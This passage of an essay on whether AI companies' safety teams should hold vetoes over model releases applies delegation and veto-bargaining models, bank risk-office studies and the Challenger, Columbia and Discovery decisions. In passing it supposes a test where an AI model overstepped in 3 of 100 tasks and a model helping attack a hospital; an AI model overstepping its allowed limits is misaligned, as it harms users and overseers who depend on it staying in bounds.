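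In their model, a subordinate looks for projects and the boss promises to approve what he proposes. If a project would give her a negative payoff, Y_L, she can save −Y_L by breaking her promise. But the subordinate then stops trusting her and searches less hard, so she loses the benefits of delegation in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, a gain that recurs forever is worth the gain divided by r today. She keeps her promise if that value exceeds −Y_L, that is, if her gain from delegation exceeds −r·Y_L per period.

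The same arithmetic can be adapted to a promise to honour a safety team's refusals, though Baker, Gibbons and Murphy did not study safety teams. −Y_L is then the profit the company gives up when it accepts a refusal. The gain is whatever the promise brings in each period, perhaps more thorough testing and fewer resignations. Suppose that gain is worth $20 million.

If a refusal costs 100 and r is 0.05, the threshold is 5, and the promise holds comfortably. If a refusal costs 400 and r is 0.2, the threshold is 80, and the chief executive breaks her promise. Making only one of these changes would put the threshold at exactly 20, where she is indifferent between keeping her promise and breaking it.

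The rate r is higher for anyone who cares less about later periods, so it need not equal a bank's interest rate. A chief executive who thinks the next model will decide the competition, or that she will soon lose her job, behaves as if r were large. A promise made in a period of weak competition can therefore fail once competition intensifies, even if its wording stays the same.

In the model, a company that has honored a team's past refusals may also still overrule a more costly one. At r = 0.05, the promise holds for any refusal that costs less than 400, so a team could win ten refusals costing 100 each and still lose an eleventh costing 500. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result for a boss who wants a reputation for restraint. She leaves her subordinates alone on matters that are less important to her and overrules them on important ones. Without a reputation to protect, she would overrule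 them whenever she knew enough to disagree.

A team that doubts the promise will search less even before anyone breaks it. In the earlier example, the return to searching was 0.7 with a secure right and 0.4 with none. If the team expects the chief executive to take the right back in half of all clashes, the return falls to 0.55.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy concluded that formal delegation requires separate ownership. A company that wants to give away a division's decisions permanently has to sell the division or spin it off, because an owner who keeps the assets can still overrule decisions about their use. Courts also enforce contracts between companies, but a department that sues its own chief executive over an internal policy is unlikely to succeed. For a safety team, the nearest equivalent to separate ownership would be an outside body with its own legal right to stop a release. Aghion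 and Tirole's model may better describe arrangements between that and a plain promise, such as a rule that only the board can change.

Aghion and Tirole also model rights that the boss can take back at some loss to herself, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can stop him later. If stopping him means a loss of 50, she does so when it would prevent a loss of 80 but not when it would prevent a loss of 30. Overriding a safety team works in much the same way. If the chief executive has to explain an override to the board in writing and expects two senior researchers to resign over it, she will accept some refusals that she would otherwise have overridden, but probably not the most expensive ones.

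### A veto compared with a plan

The models so far deal with who finds things out. Political economists have a simpler model for cases in which both sides already know what they want. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, studied votes on public spending in which officials make one proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level the law set in advance.

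A scale from 0 to 10 can represent how openly a company releases a model. At 0 the company doesn't release the model, and at 10 everyone can use it without restrictions. The safety team wants 3, which might mean a few vetted customers and close monitoring. The product team wants 10. If nobody can stop the product team, the result is 10.

Now suppose the safety team has a veto and dislikes outcomes above and below its ideal of 3 equally. Releasing nothing is 3 steps from that ideal, and so is 6, so the team will accept anything up to 6, assuming it approves when indifferent. The product team knows this and proposes 6. If the safety team had planning authority instead, it would choose 3.

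The safety team never uses its veto in this example, yet the veto has moved the result from 10 to 6.

A veto is still much weaker than the power to propose the plan. The product team keeps all the gains from compromise and leaves the safety team no better off than if the company had released nothing. The veto's effect also depends on what the safety team wants. A safety team with an ideal of 1 would hold the product team to 2, but one with an ideal of 5 or more would accept 10, so its veto would change nothing.

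In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) describe the same logic on a line from 0 to 1 and ask why the veto-holder doesn't simply demand her ideal. One answer is that she depends on the proposer for options, as a manager depends on a search committee for candidates. A safety team can likewise refuse a badly protected model, but it may lack the engineers to build a better one. Planning authority has the same problem, since a team that writes 3 into the plan still needs somebody to build 3.

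### What happens after a refusal

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a proposer gains more when the fallback is worse. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without asking voters depended on what it had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 figure would now spend more, because their voters would be left with a nearly empty school budget if they rejected the district's proposal. They suggested this as a test but had not yet carried it out.

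A safety team's fallback is whatever the company does after a refusal. If a refusal keeps an older, more fault-prone model on sale, and the safety team considers that outcome 5 steps from its ideal instead of 3, it will accept anything up to 8. A product team can therefore gain bargaining power by leaving the old model unrepaired.

Conversely, voters may do better when officials can raise some tax without their approval, a result Romer and Rosenthal found paradoxical. Suppose the company may always make a small release at 2, whatever the safety team thinks. That is only 1 step from the team's ideal of 3, so the team now accepts nothing above 4, and the product team proposes 4. The safety team ends up closer to its ideal than when it could block the small release.

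Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, extended this analysis to a model in which an agent with private information proposes a decision and the principal can veto it in favour of a default. He showed that, under certain conditions, a veto with a well-chosen default can achieve any result that a more complicated arrangement could. On the release line, a default of 3 would give the safety team exactly what planning authority gives it. The principal must also commit to the default in advance, because if she can choose freely after a veto she will overrule too often, and the agent will change his proposals in response.

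Economists disagree about whether an organisation should want a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss who keeps a veto over a better-informed subordinate usually does worse than one who lets him decide, unless their conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which the veto is better if it makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are likely enough. Mylovanov argues that the default, meaning the outcome if a proposal is vetoed, helps to explain such conflicting results. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that a veto is one of the best arrangements for a principal if the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts and she is more averse than he is to the risks of departing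 from the status quo. A sales team that wants every launch and a board that fears a disaster would roughly fit these conditions.

### What a count of vetoes measures

In the simple model, the safety team never vetoes a proposal, because the product team knows the most it will accept. Vetoes appear once the product team has to guess. Suppose it thinks the safety team's ideal is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. A proposal of 2 would always pass. A proposal of 6 would pass two times in three, for an average outcome of 4, and a proposal of 10 would pass one time in three, for an average of about 3.3. If the product team cares about the average and may make only one proposal, it chooses 6, which a safety team with an ideal of 1 vetoes. A run of vetoes may therefore mean mainly that the product team is bad at predicting what the safety team will accept.

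Kartik and colleagues let the proposer offer a menu of options. If he is worried enough about a refusal, he may do best to offer everything between the status quo and his own ideal. A safety team offered that menu would choose 3, as it would under planning authority. This gives the team a reason to keep its limits somewhat unclear, but if it publishes them, engineers can build to them from the start.

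An unused veto may also have no effect. Suppose the chief executive wants 10 as well, and the trust she would lose by overriding a refusal matters as much to her as 7 steps. A refusal would leave the outcome at 0, which is 10 steps from what she wants, so she would override it. Everyone can predict this, so the product team proposes 10, the safety team doesn't bother to refuse, and the record again shows no vetoes and no overrides.

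Aghion and Tirole warned that self-censorship distorts any count of overruled subordinates. They suggested other measures of real authority, including whom people in the organisation court. If product managers visit the safety team months before a launch to ask what it would accept, the veto is probably affecting their decisions.

### Where safety teams fit badly

Economists have since run laboratory experiments on some of these models, but an experiment can only test how people behave when the model's assumptions hold. Several of those assumptions are doubtful for safety teams.

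In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person who searches for information learns either what every plan is worth or nothing. Safety tests usually provide only partial information. Two people can study the same result, that an AI model overstepped in 3 of 100 tasks, and disagree about how it will behave with a million customers. The right to decide then matters even when both sides have all the available information.

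In the veto example, unclear evidence should in principle make a careful safety team stricter. Suppose plans are equally likely to turn out 2 higher or 2 lower than they look, so one that looks like 6 could turn out as 4 or 8. If the team's loss is the square of the distance from 3, which means it minds large misses much more than small ones, it should refuse any plan that looks higher than about 5.2. In practice, a chief executive may treat doubt as a reason to go ahead, and ask the team to prove that the release is dangerous.

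The model also assumes that nobody knows in advance which action is right, and that the agent's job is to come up with ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, in which both sides know what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behavior. Safety staff do both. Looking for new kinds of failure takes initiative, which the fear of being ignored may discourage. But when safety staff check whether engineers followed an agreed procedure, they are monitors, and a right to stop the work may simply make the engineers more careful.

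The hardest problem is that nobody observes the accidents that refusals prevent, while the lost sales appear in the next quarter's accounts. A chief executive will keep a promise to honour refusals only if she can see what she gains from it. In the easier case above, the gain was 20 and the threshold for keeping the promise was 5. If she notices only a quarter of the gain, she sees a gain of 5, which is exactly at the threshold.

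Some of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, and she counts that harm only as far as she cares about them or expects to pay for it. The models also don't depend on the safety team's ideal of 3 being right. The arithmetic would be the same if the team were too strict, or if it had grown lenient after years of working with the product team.

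## Experiments and statistical studies in other organisations

Economists can test parts of these models by paying volunteers to play a game with or without a decision right and comparing what they do. Banks offer a rougher test with far more at stake, because they publish some facts about the rank and pay of their risk officers, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit cautious and reckless banks at about the same time.

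### Keeping authority when it costs money

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive delegates a decision whenever the extra searching this encourages from her subordinate is worth more to her than the control she loses. But real people seem to want control for its own sake. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran an experiment in which players could keep authority over a decision or delegate it, and they often kept it when delegating would have earned them more. Those in control also put in more effort than was in their financial interest, while many subordinates put in too little.

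Even a slight preference for control could lead a chief executive to keep a decision she would do better to delegate. In the earlier example, a chief executive who agreed closely with her safety team got about 0.81 by delegating and 0.74 by keeping the decision. If being in charge is worth more than 0.07 to her, she keeps it. She may also lose more by keeping it than the model predicts, because the 0.74 assumes that the overruled team still finds the answer with probability 0.4. If the team becomes discouraged and that probability drops to 0.2, she gets about 0.67.

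A company's refusal to give its safety team a veto is therefore weak evidence that anyone there considered the idea and concluded it would be harmful. The experiment is less useful for estimating how often a preference for control leads to such refusals. A preference worth a few dollars in a laboratory may be trivial compared with a launch worth hundreds of millions, though people who become chief executives presumably like being in charge more than most people do.

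### Who gets the blame

Delegating a decision can also protect the person who delegates it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) gave groups of four students in Zurich 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. One student, called the dictator, could choose an even split of 5 points each, or an uneven split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second student, the delegate, and 1 point each to the other two, the receivers. He could also leave the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. Afterwards, one receiver, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

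In the main version, with 144 students, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the uneven split himself. If the dictator delegated and the delegate chose the uneven split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Dictators apparently anticipated this, as 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish them, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the even split and 4.73 for the uneven one.

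Whether delegation changed the split matters just as much for safety teams. When receivers could punish but dictators could not delegate, 38 per cent of groups ended with the uneven split. When dictators could also delegate, 39 per cent did. Delegating the decision shifted the blame but barely changed the outcomes, although with only 32 and 36 groups in the two conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

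The threat of blame seems to have made the delegates fairer. Without punishment, 6 dictators delegated, and 5 of their 6 delegates chose the uneven split. With punishment, 8 of 20 delegates did. The numbers are small, but they point to an incentive that the absorption view tends to overlook. A safety team that expects to be blamed for a bad release has a reason to refuse more releases, even if the chief executive gave it the decision in order to protect herself.

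When 96 other students played ten rounds in changing groups, receivers went on punishing mainly the delegate. Dictators learned to delegate more often, and the share who did so rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. Delegating to a die protected dictators less than delegating to a person. A dictator lost 2.98 points when the die produced the uneven split, much more than when a human delegate chose it.

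Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that explained the punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Let p be the chance of the bad outcome before anybody acts, and q the chance once the dictator has delegated. If the delegate then picks the bad outcome, the chance becomes 1. Each person's responsibility is his share of the total rise. When q is higher than p, the shares are:

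Dictator: (q − p)/(1 − p)

Delegate: (1 − q)/(1 − p)

Suppose outsiders think there is a 0.5 chance that a company will release a faulty model. The chief executive gives the decision to a reviewer who is known to pass nine out of ten faulty models, and he passes this one. Her share of the responsibility is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 80 per cent. If she had chosen a reviewer who passes only half of them, her share would be zero. By this measure, she cannot escape blame by appointing somebody who will say yes, as long as outsiders know how often he does.

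A later experiment suggests that people are less discerning. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) gave the delegate only two unfair outcomes to choose between, so the measure would assign all the responsibility to the dictator. Yet dictators who delegated lost less to punishment and earned more than those who acted directly, and the delegate was punished more than when the dictator made the choice. A delegate who could only trigger a random draw between the two outcomes received no extra punishment. People apparently blame whoever made a choice, however little the choice mattered. A safety team that can only choose between two launch dates, neither of which leaves time to repair the model, is in much the same position.

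Shifting blame can fail when it is too obvious. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, kept the decision with the dictator and let a spokesperson announce it. Where there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. According to the published version, *Shifting Blame?* (2018), spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while dictators tended to explain why the decision was necessary. Receivers seem to have seen the regret as an attempt to dodge responsibility. A company that sends its head of safety to apologise for a release she did not control might get a similar reaction.

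In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the receivers knew exactly who had made each decision, while the public usually learns only that a company has released a model. The delegate also gained as much as the dictator from the uneven split, whereas safety staff usually gain less from a launch than product managers do, unless they hold a lot of company shares. Safety staff can also resign to avoid a decision they do not want to make. The experiment therefore applies best to a company that publicly names its safety team as having approved a release.

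### Strong risk offices at banks

Banks' risk officers are among the closest counterparts to safety teams. They review what colleagues want to do for profit, and some of those colleagues earn bonuses for taking the risks the officers are supposed to limit. For *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) collected data on risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1994 to 2009.

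Ellul and Yerramilli combined six of these facts into an index. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer (the executive in charge of risk across the whole company), whether that officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board committee overseeing risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee.

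Their main outcome was tail risk, meaning exposure to rare but large losses. They measured it as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. That fall averaged 4.7 per cent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis, an ordinary gap between two banks, had about 11 per cent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

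Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 per cent. A 13 per cent reduction would turn a fall of 4.7 per cent on a bad day into one of about 4.1 per cent.

Caution may lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves found some support for this objection. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk offices the most, as they should have if banks learned from their losses, and their offices remained weaker than other banks' in the following decade. Each bank seems to have had a settled attitude to risk that bad experience did little to change.

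Ellul and Yerramilli answered the objection in two ways. First, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any attitude that stays the same. The 13 per cent comes from this comparison. Second, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, and used the prediction in place of the actual index. This works if the behaviour of similar-sized banks affected a bank's later losses only through its risk office. The result held up, but the assumption is open to doubt because a 1999 law lifted some restrictions on banks and may have affected large and small ones differently. Ellul and Yerramilli claimed only that changing attitudes could not entirely explain their findings.

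It is also unclear how the risk offices reduced the losses. Banks with a high index held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this relation weakened once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the largest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

Banks with stronger risk offices had better share returns in the crisis years, but not in ordinary years. Investors therefore gave managers little reason to maintain a strong risk office until the crisis, when it was too late to build one. This bears on whether a chief executive will keep her promises to a safety team.

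### Pay, rank and reporting line

A company copying the successful banks would need to know which part of the index mattered. Ellul and Yerramilli split it into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with board oversight. Over the full period, only pay was related to tail risk when they compared different banks, and neither pay nor oversight was when they compared each bank with itself over time.

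The pay figures are also partly guesswork. American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of cases. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive, which probably overstates the pay of many officers. They argued that this assumption made a relation harder to find.

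Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to individual decisions in *Financial regulation and securitization* (2009), which looked at mortgages. As Ellul and Yerramilli describe it, borrowers defaulted less often on loans from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the pay of the top five executives. Defaults reflect a lender's decisions more directly than share prices do, because somebody at the lender had to approve each loan. But careful lenders may simply pay their risk managers more. Elsewhere, Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure as one of the finance chief's power, and a finance chief's pay reflects much besides control over risk.

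Pay is also hard to use as a measure at AI companies because researchers there may hold valuable shares. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk officer's pay by salary and cash bonus, leaving out shares and options. Doubling a safety lead's salary might raise her standing among other executives, but giving her the same money in shares could make her more reluctant to delay a launch, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

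A risk officer's reporting line determines who hears the officer's warnings and who can fire the officer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks and savings institutions, which lost an average of 38 per cent of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues concluded that it may be a mistake for all of a bank's senior executives to report to the chief executive, whose interest in growth can conflict with the risk officer's job.

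This result, which often appeals to people who design safety teams, rests on very few banks. Aebi and colleagues had data on reporting lines for a subset of 85 large banks. The risk officer reported to the board at 7 of these and to the chief executive at 6. If one of the 7 banks had avoided a 70-point fall for an unrelated reason, such as a lucky choice of region, that would have raised the group's average by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues controlled for size, capital and other features, but with so few banks in each group, statistical adjustment can't remove much of the effect of luck.

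A risk officer's rank alone seems to have made little difference. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board had almost exactly the same share returns in the crisis as banks without one, and a separate risk committee did not help either.

A board may not want to hear the warnings. In some of Aebi and colleagues' comparisons, banks with more independent directors did worse in the crisis, as did banks with more directors from the finance industry. Aebi and colleagues suggest that such boards had pushed for profits before the crisis and accepted the risks involved. A safety lead who reports to the board of an AI company bypasses the chief executive, but the board may be no more receptive if investors have filled it with people who want rapid growth.

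### Risk officers by law

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly removed banks' choice over how to organise risk oversight, whether or not they were cautious. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment on 94 banks, with data from 2005 to 2015.

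The study first compared banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer with banks that already had them. If risk fell by 10 per cent in both groups, something other than the new committees and officers must have caused the fall. The study then compared banks just above the size limits with banks just below them, on the reasoning that a bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law applies only to the larger one.

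Neither comparison showed that committees or officers reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it, though the second did not confirm this. Yet risk at banks fell markedly after Congress passed the Act. Banks may have responded to other parts of the Act, or to the growing attention to risk in general, which is reflected in their annual reports. The average report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

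These banks had no committee or risk officer until the law required one, so they were probably the least interested in listening to either. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anybody with "risk" in the job title as a risk officer, and could not tell whether the officer had the required expertise or reported to the people the law named. Some banks may have complied by changing a title. The result is still a warning to legislators who might require AI companies to appoint a safety officer, because a law can create a post more easily than it can make anyone listen to the person who holds it.

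A bank may also create a committee for show without any legal pressure. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters of financial companies that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008. Hines and Peters concluded that the committees had a largely symbolic effect, roughly as Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling would predict.

### How a risk office can license risk

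Appointing a risk officer might increase a bank's risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, started from the fact that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and that banks' holdings of new, complex derivatives then rose sharply. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues' summary, the evidence covers 1995 to 2010 and links appointing a risk officer to greater use of these contracts.

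One of the two mechanisms Pernell, Jung and Dobbin proposed is that the risk officers themselves favoured the derivatives. They had come to see their job as maximising risk-adjusted returns, or the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk it takes. Pernell said that risk officers played up their ability to increase profits rather than their ability to reduce risk, according to a University of Toronto account.

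An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one trade is expected to earn 6 with a risk of 3, and another is expected to earn 4 with a risk of 1. The risk officer recommends the second because its ratio of expected earnings to risk is better, 4 against 2. The traders then make that trade four times. If all four tend to go wrong together, the bank expects to earn 16 with a risk of 4. Its ratio is still 4, but it carries more risk than if it had made the first trade once. The danger is greater if the contract is new and nobody has seen it fail badly, because the officer will probably underestimate its risk.

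The other mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a senior risk officer, other managers could assume that someone else was dealing with risk and check their own decisions less carefully.

Suppose a trading desk considers 100 bad trades a year and stops 80 of them itself. Without a risk office, 20 go through. If the bank adds a risk office that catches half of the bad trades that reach it, only 10 go through. But if the traders relax because the office exists and stop only 50, then 50 reach the office and 25 go through, which is more than with no office at all. The office's record would look better, because it would stop 25 bad trades a year instead of 10, even though the bank had become less safe.

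A company could mistake a safety team's veto for a success in this way. If product engineers stop looking for faults because the safety team will find them, the number of vetoes rises as the models get worse. A company could check for this by counting the faults engineers find before handing over a model, and comparing the counts from before and after the safety team received its veto.

The evidence for the mechanisms is weaker than the reasoning behind them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk offices, but either could have led to the other. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first. Holding more derivatives also does not necessarily mean losing more money on them, and banks use some derivatives to reduce risk.

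### Why the bank studies disagree

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin looked at derivatives, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at losses on the worst days. A bank with a strong risk officer might trade more derivatives than its rivals and still avoid the most dangerous ones. Ellul and Yerramilli found no clear relation between a bank's pre-crisis index and the volume of derivatives it traded during the crisis, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the licensing account.

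The studies also define a risk officer differently. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had one by 2008, so for that year their index can only distinguish stronger offices from weaker ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with a risk officer to banks without one. It is quite possible that hiring a risk officer has no effect on average but that a powerful one still helps. Balasubramanyan and colleagues interpret the two studies this way.

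Reporting lines explain less than one might hope. The Dodd-Frank Act required risk officers to report to a board committee, which should have helped if Aebi and colleagues were right about the 7 banks. The lack of a clear benefit may be because the law also kept the reporting line to the chief executive, or because some banks ignored the rule, but the data are not enough to tell.

The two studies conflict more directly on executive rank. Ellul and Yerramilli include it in their index, but it made no difference to share returns in Aebi and colleagues' larger sample. That sample includes many small banks, where an executive title may mean less, and Ellul and Yerramilli never tested rank by itself.

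The results seem to depend most on whether the bank wanted the office. The favourable results come from banks that chose to pay a risk officer well or to have one report to the board, while the discouraging result comes from banks that acted only when Dodd-Frank required it. If banks with strong risk offices also tend to have management that is willing to listen, some of the effect found in studies of banks that chose to have such offices will be due to the management's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli's comparison of each bank with itself over time is the best evidence that the office adds something, but it cannot rule out that a new chief executive made the bank more cautious and strengthened the risk office at the same time.

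The bank studies measured titles, pay, committees and reporting lines, which may all affect how much people heed a risk officer's advice. None recorded whether the officer could refuse a trade, so the studies are evidence about real authority, and only indirectly about vetoes.

### A minority of the votes

German law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies with more than 500 staff. Board seats might seem closer to a veto because their holders vote. Economists have long debated how these seats affect wages and investment.

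Suppose a board has nine members, three of them elected by the workers, and decides by majority. If the other six all vote to close a factory, the workers' representatives lose six to three. They can stop the closure only if at least two of the other six join them. With a veto, they could stop it alone. A study that found no effect from such seats would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a veto. If a study did find an effect, the workers' representatives had probably informed or persuaded other board members, or changed what managers were willing to propose.

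A single safety representative on a nine-member release committee would have even less power, since she would need four of the other eight members to vote with her to block a launch. Seeing the test results and hearing the arguments would have some value, and the company could tell the public that safety staff took part in the decision. If Oexl's results apply, the public might then blame her for a launch she had voted against, unless the committee published its votes.

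### How much carries over to AI companies

The bank studies' numbers carry over poorly to AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli had up to sixteen years of data on 72 companies, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they change their rules every year or two. Nobody could separate the effects of pay, rank and reporting line with so few cases. Researchers can also use a bank's share price to measure its bad days. If an AI model helped a criminal attack a hospital, the company's share price might hardly move, so its investors have even less reason than a bank's to reward people who prevent such harm.

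The licensing argument may apply to AI companies better than the bank data behind it, since it depends only on people becoming less careful when they believe somebody else is checking, and engineers could do that as easily as traders. The danger is smaller where the safety team tests things that product engineers never tested, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the engineers had no checks of their own to relax.

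## Vetoes in spaceflight, aircraft, cars and software

Unlike the bank studies, engineering cases can show what happened to a refusal. An inquiry into a fatal accident often establishes who objected, who decided, who could override whom, what the consequences of a delay would have been and who else was pressing for a decision. But nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that someone rightly stopped, so the official record overrepresents vetoes that failed.

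### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had tried to stop the launch. They expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C), and cold rubber is slow to move into place. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past a seal and left jet-black soot. The engineers recommended against flying below that temperature.

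The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the subsequent conference call between Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto that evening.

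Thiokol's engineers did not control how the company used its veto. The company asked for a break in the call, and its managers and about ten engineers talked for half an hour. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. One was Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, who had presented the original recommendation against launching. The most senior of the four told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

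Lund testified that contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the contractor could not. Boisjoly had no figures for the effect of cold, and someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. With evidence this mixed, whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

A temperature limit agreed in advance would have helped the engineers. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. He also complained that the new criterion might keep NASA from flying until April. The launch director later testified that he would have held the launch if he had known of the 53°F limit.

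NASA did have a written trigger for another joint in the booster. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.171 inches, though a review had predicted at most 0.070. Mulloy placed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly, on the next six flights, then waived it for all six. The officials above him did not know the constraint existed.

They did not hear about the argument over the cold either. Late that night Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought people at his level had resolved the matter. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, and NASA managers told him that it was not his concern.

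NASA's safety staff played no part, and the commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The agency's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling them to reconsider, and the senior Thiokol manager said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

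### Columbia and the technical authority

After Challenger, the commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office whose head reported to the administrator, the agency's chief. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had punched a hole in the wing during launch, which caused the breakup.

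The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of NASA's safety office had never received direct authority over safety. Safety staff still got much of their funding from the programmes they checked, and a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But during Columbia's flight, the safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent, and managers declined to order pictures of the damaged wing.

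The board recommended an independent technical authority that would write the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this body could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. The proposed body would have had both planning authority and control over exceptions, so it, rather than Mulloy, would have decided on the six O-ring waivers.

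The board's models included the US Navy's reactor programme, which had gone 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies Air Force launches. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with the corporation's involvement, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the board chose organisations it already knew to be successful, and the Air Force may also have had more money and patience than commercial customers.

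### The 2006 launch of Discovery

NASA first gave the new authority to individual engineers called warrant holders. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that shuttle managers praised the engineers' independence, but also that there was private grumbling about how long it was taking to evaluate the risks of the next flight. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that the agency later divided the role among three technical authorities, one each for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health.

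The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery flew mission STS-121. About three dozen pieces of foam on the fuel tank, called ice-frost ramps, could break off during launch. On its own risk scale, NASA rated catastrophic damage from them as probable over the life of the programme. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk. According to Kestenbaum (2006), about 20 senior officials voted at the readiness review, and two said no-go. They were Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a group of propulsion engineers also called the risk unacceptable.

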